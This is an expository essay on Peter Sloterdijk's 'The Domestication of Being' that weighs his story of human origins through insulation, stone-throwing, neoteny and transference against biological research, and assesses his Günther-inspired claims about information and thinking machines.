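# Peter Sloterdijk's "The Domestication of Being": human origins, technology and thinking machines

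## What does the essay ask, and can Heidegger's "clearing" have a history?

Peter Sloterdijk, born in 1947, is a German philosopher who taught for many years in Karlsruhe. He became known in 1983 with *Critique of Cynical Reason*, an unlikely bestseller according to Elden and Mendieta's *Being-With as Making Worlds*. His largest work is *Spheres*, three volumes on the shared spaces in which humans live, and he wrote the essay "The Domestication of Being" while he was working on it.

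Sloterdijk (2000), in *La Domestication de l'Être*, asks how an animal living in groups could become a being that has a world. He borrows his description of that being from Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), who held that to be human is to stand in a "clearing" where things can show themselves. Sloterdijk looks for the causes in evolution, early tools and group life, where Heidegger refused to look. His answer, very roughly, is that the same unplanned process produced both humans and the clearing.

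Sloterdijk read a first version of the essay at "Cloner or not cloner", a symposium at the Centre Pompidou in Paris from 28 to 30 March 2000. According to Aphelis, a website that documents the editions, the talk was titled "Clairière turbulente" ("Turbulent clearing"). Olivier Mannoni's French translation came out that September. The German text followed in 2001 in *Nicht gerettet*, a volume of Sloterdijk's essays on Heidegger. Ian Alexander Moore and Christopher Turner's English translation of the volume, *Not Saved*, came out in 2017.

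The essay has four parts. In the first, "The great circumstances", Sloterdijk complains that philosophy has settled into moderate topics since the age of the world wars, while the extreme has moved into technology, first nuclear and now biological. In the second, he sets out his question and method. Its Latin title means "as if man were not given" and adapts an old formula for reasoning as if there were no God. In the third and longest part, he tells his story of human origins. In the fourth, "The operable man", he turns to information, machines and genetic technology.

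### The dispute over the Elmau lecture

The essay followed a scandal over "Rules for the Human Park", a lecture Sloterdijk gave in July 1999 at a conference on Heidegger at Schloss Elmau in Bavaria. He had already read it in Basel in 1997. In the lecture, he replied to Heidegger's *Letter on Humanism* of 1946. He described humanism as a long attempt to tame people by having them read, said that the age of the book was over, and asked what would form human beings now that genetic technology was arriving.

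He did so in loaded language, including the words *Selektion* (selection) and *Züchtung* (breeding). Elden and Mendieta point out that the first recalls Nazi eugenics and the camps. They think the choice perhaps unwise, but add that he said little about any actual procedure and drew mostly on older philosophical texts. He also asked who should decide about gene technology, and his call for philosophers and scientists to take part in the decision reminded people of Plato's philosopher-kings. Critics in the German press accused him of wanting to breed a superior human type. Van Tuinen (2011), in *Transgenous Philosophy*, calls that reading wilful and abusive. He also reports that Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of Frankfurt critical theory, had written to journalists with instructions for critical articles. Van Tuinen takes Sloterdijk's side throughout, so his account of who behaved badly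 needs some caution. Sloterdijk answered with open letters in *Die Zeit* declaring critical theory dead.

In the essay, Sloterdijk returns to "anthropotechnics", the word that had caused much of the trouble. He writes that people had taken it as another name for strategic planning of human biology. He says he means by it the thesis that the human being is fundamentally a product, and that anyone who wants to understand human beings has to study how they came to be made. In this sense, a lullaby or an initiation rite is as much anthropotechnics as an intervention in the genome.

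That refutes the charge that the word names a breeding programme, but it does less to answer the worry behind the charge. In an endnote, Sloterdijk gives three opponents a line each. He calls Habermas, who had protested against a "slavery of genes", an example of primitive biologism. He treats Ernst Tugendhat, who had remarked that there is no gene for morality, as an example of helpless humanism. He accuses the Catholic philosopher Robert Spaemann, who had defended human dignity against genetic technology, of both. Sloterdijk claims that none of them has any grasp of how humans evolved.

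But their concern doesn't depend on any view of the Stone Age. Someone who chooses another person's genes exercises a power over them that they never consented to and can never exercise in return. And if morality comes from upbringing and argument, no laboratory can produce it. The fact that unplanned processes shaped humans in the past has no bearing on who, if anyone, may now shape them on purpose. Van Tuinen notes that Sloterdijk, in his open letter to the journalist Thomas Assheuer, distinguished legitimate medical improvement for individuals from illegitimate biopolitics for groups, but the thesis that humans are products gives no reason to draw the line there.

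### Heidegger's clearing and Uexküll's environment

The example of a lectern is enough to explain most of what Sloterdijk needs from Heidegger's vocabulary. Merkl (2011), in *Von der Geworfenheit zur Getragenheit*, goes back to a 1919 lecture in which Heidegger asked his students to look at the lectern. They see it as a lectern, with its place, its purpose and a whole setting around it, perhaps including a memory of who stood behind it an hour ago or some annoyance at having to sit in front of it. They do not first register a brown surface that reflects light of a certain wavelength and then work out what it must be. Heidegger later called this condition "being-in-the-world". A human being finds itself from the start among things that mean something, and is never a mind that exists by itself and only afterwards makes contact with objects.

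An *ontic* statement is about a particular thing, for example that the lectern weighs thirty kilos or belongs to the university. Asking what it is for a lectern to be at all, or how the being of a useful object differs from that of a person, raises an *ontological* question. Heidegger's "ontological difference" is the difference between things that are and their being, which is not itself another thing.

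The *clearing* (in German *Lichtung*) belongs on the ontological side. Heidegger used the word for the openness in which things can appear to humans as being there at all. A clearing in a wood is a gap among the trees, not another tree. It lets people see the trees, but they easily overlook it because they are looking at the trees. Sloterdijk begins his essay with Heidegger's similar remark that common sense fails to see the world because so many things are in the way.

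The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) had argued that every animal lives in its own environment (*Umwelt*), which Triviño Cuéllar (2018), in *Aclarando el claro*, describes as a circuit of meaning between outer stimuli and the organism's inner world. Uexküll's best-known example is the tick, which waits on a twig until it smells the butyric acid that mammals give off, drops, and uses warmth and touch to find a patch of bare skin. The moon and the footpath play no part in its life. Heidegger took up this idea in his lectures of 1929–30. He called the animal "poor in world" and placed it between the stone, which has no world, and the human being, who forms one. A dog may treat the lectern as an obstacle, but on this view the dog cannot encounter it *as* a lectern.

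Sloterdijk makes the contrast harsher. He calls an environment an "ontological cage", where whatever lies outside reaches the animal only as far as it is biologically relevant. He says that animals are born but do not "come into the world". An animal's dealings with its environment are about success in feeding, breeding and staying alive, while truth is at stake in human dealings with the world.

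The essay's title comes from another phrase of Heidegger's. In the *Letter on Humanism* he denied that language is a tool an organism uses to express itself, and called it "the house of Being", in which humans dwell. Sloterdijk noticed how many of the text's words are spatial (house, nearness, homeland, dwelling) and decided to take them almost literally, though most people read the phrase as a figure of speech. If humans became human by moving into a house, the process was a *domestication* in an unusually wide sense, and one can ask what kind of place that first house was, long before anyone built walls.

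### "With Heidegger against Heidegger"

Heidegger would not have asked this. He rejected anthropology, whether by philosophers or field researchers. In the *Letter* he wrote that living creatures are probably the hardest beings for us to think about, because they are our nearest kin and yet an abyss separates us from them. The divine, he added, might even seem closer. Sloterdijk reads the passage as indirect support for placing humans so high, but he concedes that Heidegger does not encourage anyone to ask how the abyss opened.

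So Sloterdijk proposes to think "with Heidegger against Heidegger" and asks how humans came to the clearing. He fully accepts Heidegger's description of the clearing but sets aside his ban on anthropology. He calls the inquiry *onto-anthropology* because it has to account for both the openness and the former animal that now stands in it. He also thinks two events made the question pressing: the atomic bombing of Japan in August 1945 and the news of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997. After these events, he argues, people have to ask what sort of creature can do such things, and they cannot find the answer by comparing humans with animals.

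One of Sloterdijk's two rules is to presuppose neither the human being nor the world. Popular accounts of human origins constantly break this rule. They bring an ape down from the trees and then derive the human being from it, as if the human had been inside it all along, or they treat the open world as a finished place that an ape only had to enter. A proper account has to start with something really pre-human, in surroundings that are not yet a world, and show both changing together.

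The other rule concerns who or what produced the human being. Sloterdijk says that we do not know and should put up with not knowing, because both traditional answers assume what they are meant to explain. If God made man, God must already have known what a man was, and if man made himself, he must already have been man in order to do so. Sloterdijk blames the grammar of sentences of the form "X makes Y", which puts a maker above the thing made and so places the human being at the start of the story that should end with it. He also warns about the word "evolution", which people have used since the late eighteenth century to fill the maker's place, often as if it were a goddess with a long-term plan. The inquiry needs a mechanism that worked without anyone directing it.

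Sloterdijk knows that the two rules are in tension. He thinks that explaining humans from above, by something greater than they are, doesn't explain them at all. Explanations from below, based on bones, climate and behaviour, do explain something, but he thinks they have always left something out because their authors lose sight of the clearing. He wants an explanation from below that also accounts for the clearing as Heidegger understood it.

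### What a "philosophical fantasy" may claim

Sloterdijk calls the result a "philosophical fantasy" rather than a speculation or an essay, because he wants to reconstruct the human being, a product of evolution, from a point at which it did not yet exist. The fantasy is meant to keep him from assuming the human being he has to explain, and from forgetting it in the excitement of explaining. He says he never leaves his starting point, the clearing and the present state of civilisation.

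Mussi (2007), in *Préludes à Sphères*, considers this label important. He connects it with the literary fantastic, which the critic Tzvetan Todorov defined as stories of a strange event that leave the reader wavering between a natural and a supernatural explanation. Mussi argues that Sloterdijk's tale also leaves readers unsure whether to believe it. It rests on scientific data but is not bound by them, much like the stories that Hobbes and Rousseau told about the birth of society. Mussi thinks a literal reading misses the main thing, which is that Sloterdijk turns the matter into a story.

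This seems too generous. If nobody has to decide whether a tale is true, no fossil can count against it. That suited Rousseau, who granted that his state of nature may never have existed and used it to judge the institutions of his own day. But Sloterdijk wants to know how something actually came about. Only a few pages after introducing the label, he writes that "the reality" is that something pre-human became human, and he relies on anatomists and anthropologists such as Louis Bolk and Paul Alsberg, whom he thinks his contemporaries neglect. The label can fairly cover scenes that no one witnessed, but not claims about skulls, infants and stone tools, which are true or false in the ordinary way.

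### Can facts about animals explain the clearing?

Sloterdijk himself states the objection that followers of Heidegger make on principle, which is that he would be misusing something "merely ontic" to settle something ontological. An archaeologist can identify a chipped pebble as a tool only if it already appears to her as something, about which she can be right or wrong. In Heidegger's terms, she is standing in the clearing. Every other fact about early hominids reaches her in the same way, so however many she collects, each presupposes the openness she hoped to explain with them.

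Sloterdijk replies that "clearing" and "becoming human" are two expressions for the same thing. An animal changed, and in changing it came to have a world; there was no clearing before that. A history of one is therefore a history of the other, and it can be written from below, starting with the animal. He also suggests that philosophy may need the inversion he is accused of to get back in touch with empirical research. Van Tuinen calls the result an "ontic history of ontological difference" and finds its interest "rather perverse", which he seems to mean as praise.

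This reply answers part of the objection. Heidegger himself wrote in *Being and Time* that there is being only as long as there are beings like us who understand it, and beings like us have not always existed. So something began, and it is hard to see why we shouldn't ask under what conditions. The circle is no great obstacle either, since physiologists use their own eyes to study the eye.

The rest still stands, I think, because explaining an event under one description may not explain it under another. A story about hominids who throw stones may explain how they came to keep predators at a distance, but not yet how a stone came to be there for them *as a stone*, something they could be mistaken about. Sloterdijk asserts, without argument, that the two expressions name one event. Even if he is right, the account of the animal might leave the clearing as puzzling as before.

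Sloterdijk is also inconsistent about where the barrier stands. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had traced human openness to the world back to the curiosity of large mammals. Sloterdijk dismisses this in a note, saying that it does not address the difference between environment and world as philosophers understand it. But if evolved curiosity cannot explain that difference, why should evolved group life and stone-throwing explain it? The reason may be that Lorenz saw a continuation where Sloterdijk wants a break, but then Sloterdijk has to explain the break.

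Triviño Cuéllar does not pursue this point. He recasts the ontological difference in evolutionary terms, as the passage from environment to world, and faults Heidegger for ignoring how humans developed biologically and culturally. Sloterdijk invites this reading, since he too speaks of an "ontological difference" between environment and world. Yet this is not the same as Heidegger's distinction between things and their being. Environment and world are two ways for a creature to live, so one can describe how a lineage moved from one to the other, whereas Heidegger's distinction does not describe stages that a lineage passes through.

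Van Tuinen sees that Sloterdijk has to give up part of his position. On his reading, Sloterdijk keeps the contrast between environment and world but no longer defines it by the ontological difference. Van Tuinen substitutes a "natal difference", his own term, which builds on Hannah Arendt's idea of natality. It means that humans are always still arriving in the world, never finished and never quite at home. The objection then no longer applies, but Sloterdijk also no longer explains the clearing as Heidegger understood it, which he had promised to do.

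The clearing arguably has a history in the more modest sense that the conditions for it have one. To defend a stronger claim, Sloterdijk would have to identify a step in his story where, for an animal, doing well turns into getting something right. He believes that four mechanisms, working together in the shelter of the group, brought about that step.

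## How does the essay say humans came about, and does biology support it?

Sloterdijk says the mechanisms worked in a *sphere*, the shared inner space of a group. He places it between a closed environment and an open world because he doesn't think a creature could have jumped straight from one to the other. The group's members touch, feed and breed in the sphere, but they can also begin to attend to things beyond their reach, such as the horizon and the stars. Merkl compares it to the tense or relaxed atmosphere in a room, which nobody can see but which the people there create between them.

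Sloterdijk thinks such spaces could change bodies as well as moods, so he compares them to hothouses, where plants that would die outside can survive. A house keeps the climate indoors different from the climate outdoors. A band of animals can do something similar without building anything, so dwelling is older than houses. It is also older than settling down, because the early groups carried their shelter with them. He recalls Heinrich Heine's description of the Bible as the portable fatherland of the Jews.

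Four mechanisms then turned life in the hothouse into human life: insulation, body exclusion, neoteny and transference. Sloterdijk says none of them could have done it alone and each fed back into the others. He sets aside a fifth, the growth of the brain, partly because it would make the account unmanageable and partly because he thinks the brain combines the effects of the other four.

### The group as a wall

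Insulation is the oldest of the four and the least specifically human. Sloterdijk takes the idea from Hugh Miller, by way of the sociologist Dieter Claessens, to whom he says he owes much of his account. The animals at the edge of a herd or troop shield those in the middle, above all mothers with their young, who then face fewer dangers and have less need to be tough. Mother and infant can spend more time on each other, and over many generations the young animal turns into a child. Because a long childhood is risky, he infers that something else must have made these groups safer.

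He goes too far when he adds that many typically human traits arose in ways that had nothing to do with adaptation. Selection continued in a different direction, since by his own account preferences within the group decided which traits spread once outside pressure eased. Darwin had already described this kind of selection and called it sexual selection.

The hothouse climate may also never have been very mild. Volk and Atkinson, in *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation* (2013), collected mortality figures for hunter-gatherers and historical populations. About a quarter of infants died in their first year, and nearly half of all children died before adulthood. Early hominids are unlikely to have done much better. Sloterdijk mentions high infant mortality as a consequence of being born so immature, but he doesn't consider that so many deaths would leave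 plenty of room for selection inside the hothouse.

Dubouclez objects in *L'homme insulaire* that protection is a condition of development but not its cause, and that a creature shut away from its surroundings might just as well lose touch with them. Sloterdijk would accept the first point, since he says that insulation by itself leads to nothing more than a very sociable ape like the bonobo.

### The thrown stone

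The second mechanism is supposed to supply what insulation lacks. In *Das Menschheitsrätsel* (1922), Paul Alsberg argued that other animals deal with their environment using their bodies, which have to adapt to it, while humans use tools instead. He called this *body exclusion*. Dubouclez explains it with the example of a suit of armour, which has to adapt to the blows while the body underneath can stay soft.

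Sloterdijk illustrates the idea with an ape on the East African savanna, more scavenger than hunter and already walking mostly upright. The ape picks up a stone, handles it as if it had two sides, one for the hand and one for the target, and throws it. Like an animal that runs away, the thrower avoids contact with an enemy, but it still has an effect and can get better at throwing. According to Dubouclez, the outcome then depends on how well one throws and no longer on whether one is stronger than the opponent.

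The thrower watches where the stone lands and can see whether the throw succeeded. Sloterdijk calls this gaze the first form of theory, and the feeling of a hit the first stage of truth beyond the animal. The thrower's field of view also widens, because distant things now matter to what it is doing. Later, hominids strike one stone against another to make a cutting edge, the first tool made with another tool. Later still, the distinction between hitting and missing carries over to calls and sentences. Sloterdijk concludes that humans descend from the stone rather than from the ape.

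Archaeology supports the general idea that tools took over work from the body. In *Impact of meat and Lower Palaeolithic food processing techniques on chewing in humans* (2016), Zink and Lieberman had volunteers chew goat meat and root vegetables, whole or prepared with simple stone tools. They calculated that an early human whose diet was one-third meat and who prepared food with such tools would have chewed 17 per cent less often and 26 per cent less forcefully than one without meat or tools. That would have allowed smaller teeth and jaws, much as Alsberg supposed.

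The evidence on throwing supports Sloterdijk less well. Roach, Venkadesan and colleagues (2013), in *Elastic energy storage in the shoulder and the evolution of high-speed throwing in Homo*, filmed experienced throwers with motion-capture cameras and restricted some of their movements with braces. They found that the human shoulder stores energy like a catapult as the arm cocks back. Chimpanzees throw too, but even adult males reach only about 30 kilometres an hour. The features that make the fast human throw possible first appear together about two million years ago, in *Homo erectus*. If Roach and colleagues are right, throwing gave the body something new to adapt to instead of freeing it from having to adapt. Sloterdijk allows that bodies went on changing, but he expects them to become softer and more delicate, which does not fit a shoulder adapted for high-speed throwing.

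The order of events is also a problem. Harmand, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *3.3-million-year-old stone tools from Lomekwi 3, West Turkana, Kenya*, described 149 stone artefacts that are older than any known member of our genus. Some archaeologists doubt that all of them come from the dated layer. If the date is right, hominids were knocking flakes off stones more than a million years before they had the anatomy for a fast throw. The cores average about three kilos, so they make poor missiles. Weak throwing could be older than these tools and have left no trace, since a stone that someone picked up and threw looks like any other stone. For the same reason, excavation is unlikely to confirm the essay's scene.

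Nyayanga in Kenya offers better support for Sloterdijk. Finestone and colleagues (2025), in *Selective use of distant stone resources by the earliest Oldowan toolmakers*, traced the rock in tools at least 2.6 million years old to sources up to 13 kilometres away. Whoever carried the rock was dealing with more than their immediate surroundings.

### An early birth and a long childhood

Because tools kept the environment at a distance, bodies inside the group could stay immature for longer. Keeping juvenile or foetal traits in adult life is called neoteny. Sloterdijk relies on the Dutch anatomist Louis Bolk, who described the human being as a primate foetus that has become sexually mature. The flat face, the thin and mostly hairless skin and the forward position of the female genitals resemble features of unborn apes.

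Bolk's explanation was weak. He thought that a hormonal change had slowed development, but as Dubouclez notes, this doesn't explain why only some parts of the body are affected. Our legs, for example, grow normally. Later work also suggests that the delay is only partial. In *Transcriptional neoteny in the human brain* (2009), Somel and colleagues compared gene activity in the prefrontal cortex of 39 humans, 14 chimpanzees and 9 macaques of various ages. One group of genes followed a delayed, more juvenile course in humans, but not all the genes they examined did. Neoteny seems to describe some human traits accurately, but not humans as a whole.

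Sloterdijk takes the other half of his argument from the Swiss zoologist Adolf Portmann, who was more interested in the timing of birth. A human baby would need about 21 months in the womb to be as mature as other primates are at birth. It is born after nine because its head would later be too big for the mother's pelvis. The group has to care for it during the missing year, serving as an external womb. Sloterdijk extends this to adults, who also live under protection. Because they could not survive outside, they have to maintain their shelter and plan ahead. In *Peter Sloterdijk's Philosophy of Technology*, Ferreira de Barros, Pavanini and Lemmens (2023) emphasize that humans also grew more dependent on the interiors they made.

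The pelvis may not determine when humans are born. In *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012) pointed out that human pregnancy is already long for a primate of our size. They calculated that a baby whose brain was as developed as a newborn chimpanzee's would need a pelvis only about three centimetres wider, and some women today have pelvises that wide. They proposed that the mother's energy limits the length of pregnancy instead. By the end of pregnancy, a woman burns about twice as much energy as she does at rest, close to the most that people can sustain for months.

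The pelvis still matters, though. Xu, Kun and colleagues (2025), in *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form*, measured scans of about 31,000 people in the UK Biobank. A larger birth canal was associated with fewer obstructed births but more pelvic floor disorders, which suggests that evolution could not have widened it without causing other harm.

A more serious problem for Sloterdijk is that the "risky" shift to earlier birth he describes looks doubtful. Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context*, compared 140 species of placental mammals. Human newborns have an unusually small share of their adult brain size, but this is mainly because the brain grows so much after birth. Only a few steps of brain development shifted from before birth to after it. The figure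 of 21 months therefore reflects how much development remains after birth more than how early birth comes. The evidence still supports the point Sloterdijk needs most, that the human brain does much of its growing among other people.

### Carrying the inside outside

A sheltered creature suffers more when its shelter breaks. Predators get into the camp, a flood destroys it, or another band carries people off as slaves. Survivors have to restore what they had from memory. Sloterdijk calls this *transference*, because they apply habits and meanings from a familiar inner space to a strange situation (the German word for habit, *Gewohnheit*, is related to *wohnen*, to dwell). He thinks religion began with transference, as a way of recovering the good state before the disaster. When groups could no longer avoid each other and had to live together, the same ability helped them form peoples and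 kingdoms. It also works on a smaller scale, as when someone who marries a stranger brings along expectations formed with parents and siblings.

The essay describes language as the general organ of transference. Language names what is near, then brings distant or frightening things into a space where people can live with them. Sloterdijk departs far from Heidegger here by placing the group before language, which is only the "second house" of Being in a phrase Merkl quotes from the German version.

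No one has tested this mechanism, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since neither the first religion nor the first sentence left a trace. The nearest evidence is *Faith after an Earthquake* (2012), in which Sibley and Bulbulia followed New Zealanders before and after the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. People in the affected region became slightly more religious, while religion declined in the rest of the country. So disaster can send people back to a religion they already know about, but the study doesn't show whether it could produce a new one.

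### Domestication without a domesticator

Sloterdijk calls the combined result a domestication without a domesticator. Domestic animals tend to be tamer, more juvenile and less hardy than their wild relatives, and humans show similar traits, though nobody bred them. They made their own habitat, which changed their bodies as a side effect. He calls early technology an indirect genetic technique.

Biologists also have a theory of self-domestication, with a proposed mechanism. In *The "Domestication Syndrome" in Mammals* (2014), Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch tried to explain why tame animals often have floppy ears, white patches and short snouts. They hypothesized, without new experiments, that selection for tameness weakens the neural crest, a group of cells in the embryo that migrate and help to form the face, the pigment cells and the adrenal glands.

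Zanella, Vitriolo and colleagues (2019) tested part of it for humans in *Dosage analysis of the 7q11.23 Williams region identifies BAZ1B as a major human gene patterning the modern human face and underlying self-domestication*. People with Williams syndrome, who have small, distinctive faces and are often very friendly, lack a stretch of chromosome 7 that includes the gene *BAZ1B*. The researchers grew neural crest cells from patients with too few or too many copies of this stretch, and found that the cells migrated less well when *BAZ1B* was less active. Many of the genes *BAZ1B* influences also differ between modern humans and Neanderthals. This is good evidence about how the modern face formed, but experiments on cultured cells can't show that humans became tamer.

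Others doubt that there is a syndrome to explain. Its most famous example is a Russian experiment in which Dmitry Belyaev and his successors bred foxes for tameness and also got spotted coats and floppy ears. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2020) traced the foxes to Canadian fur farms, where breeders had worked for decades and some of these traits already existed. They also found that few domestic species show the whole set. But in *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons*, Apostolov, Lesch and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 20,000 photographs and found that city raccoons have snouts about 3.5 per cent shorter than country ones. Nobody breeds raccoons to live in cities, so this could be an early case of what Sloterdijk describes, although diet or climate might also play a part.

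Even if the biologists' theory is right, I don't think it confirms Sloterdijk's. Wrangham proposes that human groups punished and killed violent men, so calmer people left more children. That is a new selection pressure, whereas Sloterdijk's hothouse works by relaxing old ones. The dates also differ, since the comparison with Neanderthals concerns the last several hundred thousand years, while the hothouse is supposed to have been at work since the first stone tools.

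Domestication in this sense left a creature that could learn almost anything and was a danger to itself. Sloterdijk follows Heiner Mühlmann, who thought that culture mainly serves to civilise inherited reactions to stress, including the readiness to fight. He rejects the anthropologist Arnold Gehlen's view that culture makes up for our natural weaknesses. The *primary anthropotechnics* civilise these reactions by shaping people directly. They include marriage and kinship rules, education, ritual, the roles of the sexes and age groups, and training for war. But they can only work on someone who can already learn, so they cannot explain where such a being came from. Sloterdijk needs the older story of stones and shelter to explain that.

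### Does the stone scene assume what it should explain?

To see a throw succeed, the thrower has to take the distant jackal as a target and its running away as a result of the throw. Sloterdijk comes close to saying this when he writes that anyone who produces something must see an opening in front of him, where a change can appear as his own work. But he then says that the practice of throwing produces this opening. Mussi notes that throwing presupposes an awareness that the environment can be changed, and adds that the throw becomes an origin only because we now ask about origins. Dubouclez suspects more generally that nobody can demonstrate a special human difference without presupposing it.

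Sloterdijk accepts that his inquiry is circular, since it starts from our present openness to the world and returns to it. This is harmless. He also expects the causes themselves to be circular, which is common in evolution. For example, the first throwers might have flung things at a jackal because they were frightened. If the jackal left, they would do it again, and with practice they would watch the target more closely and so throw better. This account doesn't require them to have been fully open to the world at the start.

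But then we need to know when the clearing arrives, and we can't tell from throwing. *Spontaneous planning for future stone throwing by a male chimpanzee* (Osvath, 2009) describes Santino, a chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo who piled up stones on calm mornings and threw them at visitors hours later. Santino grips, aims, hits and misses, and he even plans ahead. Either that is enough for a clearing, and Heidegger's line between animals and humans is in the wrong place, or the throwing scene leaves out something a clearing requires.

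Sloterdijk can reply that the stone was only one of several mechanisms. This is fair, but then the others, especially language, have to explain more. A thrower can miss without being wrong about anything. To be wrong, he must have, say, mistaken a log in the grass for a jackal, and calls or words would let others correct him. Sloterdijk explains what language does for people once they have it, but not how they came to have it.

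## What does the essay say about information and thinking machines?

Sloterdijk thinks language is losing its old role in transference, which was to make strange things familiar. At the start of the essay's last part, he remarks that the "house of Being" has now disappeared behind scaffolding, that even its foundations are being renovated, and that nobody knows what it will look like afterwards.

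Sloterdijk argues that more and more writing consists of digital codes and genetic transcripts, which don't make anyone feel at home. A letter from a friend abroad can make a foreign city feel less foreign. The file a phone uses to display the letter doesn't do this, and hardly anyone could read it. He says that the domain of language is shrinking while that of machine-readable text grows. Technology keeps adding things to the outside world that people will never get used to.

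Less has changed for the hand. Sloterdijk writes that humans have always stood in the clearing holding stones or the successors of stones. As humans became more powerful, they exchanged tools with handles for tools with keys, which need only the fingertips (he credits this theme to the media philosopher Vilém Flusser). He also distinguishes hard means, such as stones and blades, which built the human hothouse, from soft means, such as speech and drawing, which regulated its climate. Genetic technology joins the two directly for the first time, since it still cuts, as a stone blade does, but depends on the symbols of science to guide the cut.

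Someone working at a keyboard continues the work of the first toolmakers, but produces something in which no one is at home. Heidegger called homelessness the destiny of the modern world and described history as a long wandering. Sloterdijk suspects that this homelessness is an optical illusion. He argues that people feel like strangers among their machines partly because they have divided the world into the wrong categories.

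### Günther's argument

Sloterdijk takes this argument from Gotthard Günther (1900–1984), a German-born logician who worked in the United States on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms. Ferreira de Barros and colleagues count Günther among the main influences on Sloterdijk's view of technology.

According to Günther, classical metaphysics combines a one-valued ontology, in which being is and non-being is not, with a two-valued logic, in which a statement is either true or false and there is no third possibility (*tertium non datur*). People who think this way also tend to divide the world in two, with mind, subject and freedom on one side and matter, object and mechanism on the other.

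This division fails with artefacts. A law, a hammer and a painting each have a mental and a material component, and Sloterdijk calls such things hermaphrodites. A follower of Plato, for whom only ideas truly exist, has to treat the paper and ink of a law book as next to nothing. A strict materialist can account for the paper and ink but not the law. Sloterdijk thinks both fail because they share a grammar that can't describe such things, not because they are careless.

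In the early nineteenth century, Hegel used the term "objective spirit" for mind as it exists outside any one person's head, for example in laws and institutions. He applied it mostly to culture, and Sloterdijk thinks it stayed limited to culture until cybernetics and modern biology raised the question of objective spirit in machines and organisms. Objective spirit then became *information*, which Sloterdijk describes as a third value between thought and thing.

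A programmer might write a program that calculates the date of Easter and save it on a disk. The saved program isn't an act of thinking, because the programmer may be asleep or dead. It isn't just a pattern of magnetised spots either, since the same program could be stored as holes in a stack of cards. It can also contain a mistake. If it gives the wrong Sunday for 2049, the program is wrong even though the disk is in perfect order and obeys every law of physics, and someone who never met the programmer can find and correct the mistake.

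This is roughly what Sloterdijk means when he says that thought enters matter and stays there, where others can find it and develop it further. He also calls machines real negations. In the disk example, the programmer negated the disk's blankness by saving the program, and something now exists as a result. Sloterdijk concludes that we need an ontology with at least two values and a logic with three.

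The example supports Sloterdijk on ontology but not on logic. "Mind" and "matter" are too few categories for programs, but it is still true that the disk holds a program and that the program is wrong about 2049. Likewise, we don't need a third truth value to say that a mule is neither a horse nor a donkey. Sloterdijk seems to confuse the number of kinds of things with the number of truth values a statement can have.

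The claim that the whole tradition had nothing to say about artefacts is also doubtful, because Aristotle explained what a thing is by distinguishing its matter from its form, and two of his favourite examples were a bronze statue and a house. The word "information" comes from the Latin for giving form to something. Sloterdijk blames a "Platonic-Aristotelian" programme, but his argument works much better against Plato than against Aristotle.

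### Do machines think?

Sloterdijk derives several other sentences from "there is information": "there are systems", "there are memories", "there are cultures" and "there is artificial intelligence". He mentions artificial intelligence nowhere else in the essay and doesn't explain what he means by it.

Writing about machines in general, Sloterdijk agrees with Günther that people have credited the soul with many abilities that belong to mechanism, and have denied things many qualities that they have. Anyone who corrects both mistakes, he says, begins to see how "informed matter" could do things that resemble the work of a subject, perhaps even appearing to plan, take part in dialogue, and act spontaneously and freely.

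The word "appearance" could mean that a machine only looks as if it were planning. But if planning never needed a soul, a machine that does everything planning involves really is planning. Günther's complaint about the soul points to this bolder view. Sloterdijk's wording is more cautious, and he doesn't choose between the two views.

Sloterdijk's argument about information doesn't show that any machine thinks. In the English translation that Aphelis quotes, he says that intelligent machines hold thought "like all artifices that are culturally created". So whatever the argument proves about computers, it also proves about law books, and nobody supposes that a law book thinks. The Easter program contains a thought that someone else had to think. The argument does remove one objection to thinking machines, which is that mind and matter are too different for any arrangement of matter to do the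 work of a mind.

Sloterdijk spends most of the essay on how an animal came to stand in what Heidegger calls the clearing, and so to have a world, but he never asks whether a machine could have one. The program's mistake about 2049 is a mistake for people who want to know when Easter falls, but it makes no difference to the disk. A program that checks and corrects its own answers is a harder case. Heidegger would presumably ask whether the date is there *for* the program at all.

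Programs now do much of what he listed. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, and its successors hold conversations and draw up plans in ordinary language. Barros (2024), in *The question concerning technology in a planetary age*, also mentions AI systems that have won digital art contests and written essays that a teacher would accept. The passage was a less daring forecast than it sounds, because in 1966 a simple program called ELIZA already gave some users the impression that it understood them.

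Sloterdijk's forecast about language has held up less well. He expected machine-readable text to spread while language retreated, but chatbots learn from ordinary prose and answer in it, so language has become machine-readable text. He could still reply that chatbot text, which nobody wrote to anybody, doesn't make the world feel more like a home.

### Genes as the main case

Sloterdijk was thinking mostly about genetics. He describes several ways the mechanical reaches into the self. Drugs have altered people's minds for thousands of years, and he expects that other substances will soon produce particular mental contents. But he considers genetic technology the most spectacular case. He says that genes are only "commands" for making protein molecules, and that they are therefore the purest form of matter that carries and passes on information.

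Someone who looks for a person among the genes will therefore find neither a self nor an ordinary thing, and may fear that nothing human is left. Sloterdijk calls this fear a hysterical illusion. It comes from the same false division between self and thing. Only people who think a self must be wholly separate from things will believe that it vanishes when they find it partly depends on things.

This is a good reply to the fear, but genes are a problem for his concept of information. A programmer wrote the Easter program, but nobody wrote the genes, and by his own rule Sloterdijk can't bring in a maker. If information is what Hegel called objective spirit, it consists of thoughts somebody once had, and genes contain none. If it is any pattern in matter that produces further patterns, then genes qualify, but so does a jelly mould, and we learn nothing about minds. Sloterdijk needs the narrower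 sense to describe machines as stored reflection, but the wider one to declare the distinction between nature and culture obsolete on the grounds that both are regional states of information.

A language model doesn't fit either sense neatly. Nobody wrote the billions of numbers that determine its answers, but training derived them from human-written texts.

### "Wounded by Machines"

In another essay in *Not Saved*, "Wounded by Machines", Sloterdijk focuses more on why such developments hurt. Barros explains that Sloterdijk starts from a 1917 paper in which Freud wrote that science had injured human self-love three times. Copernicus had shown that the earth isn't at the centre of the universe, Darwin that humans share ancestors with other animals, and psychoanalysis that the conscious self doesn't control the mind.

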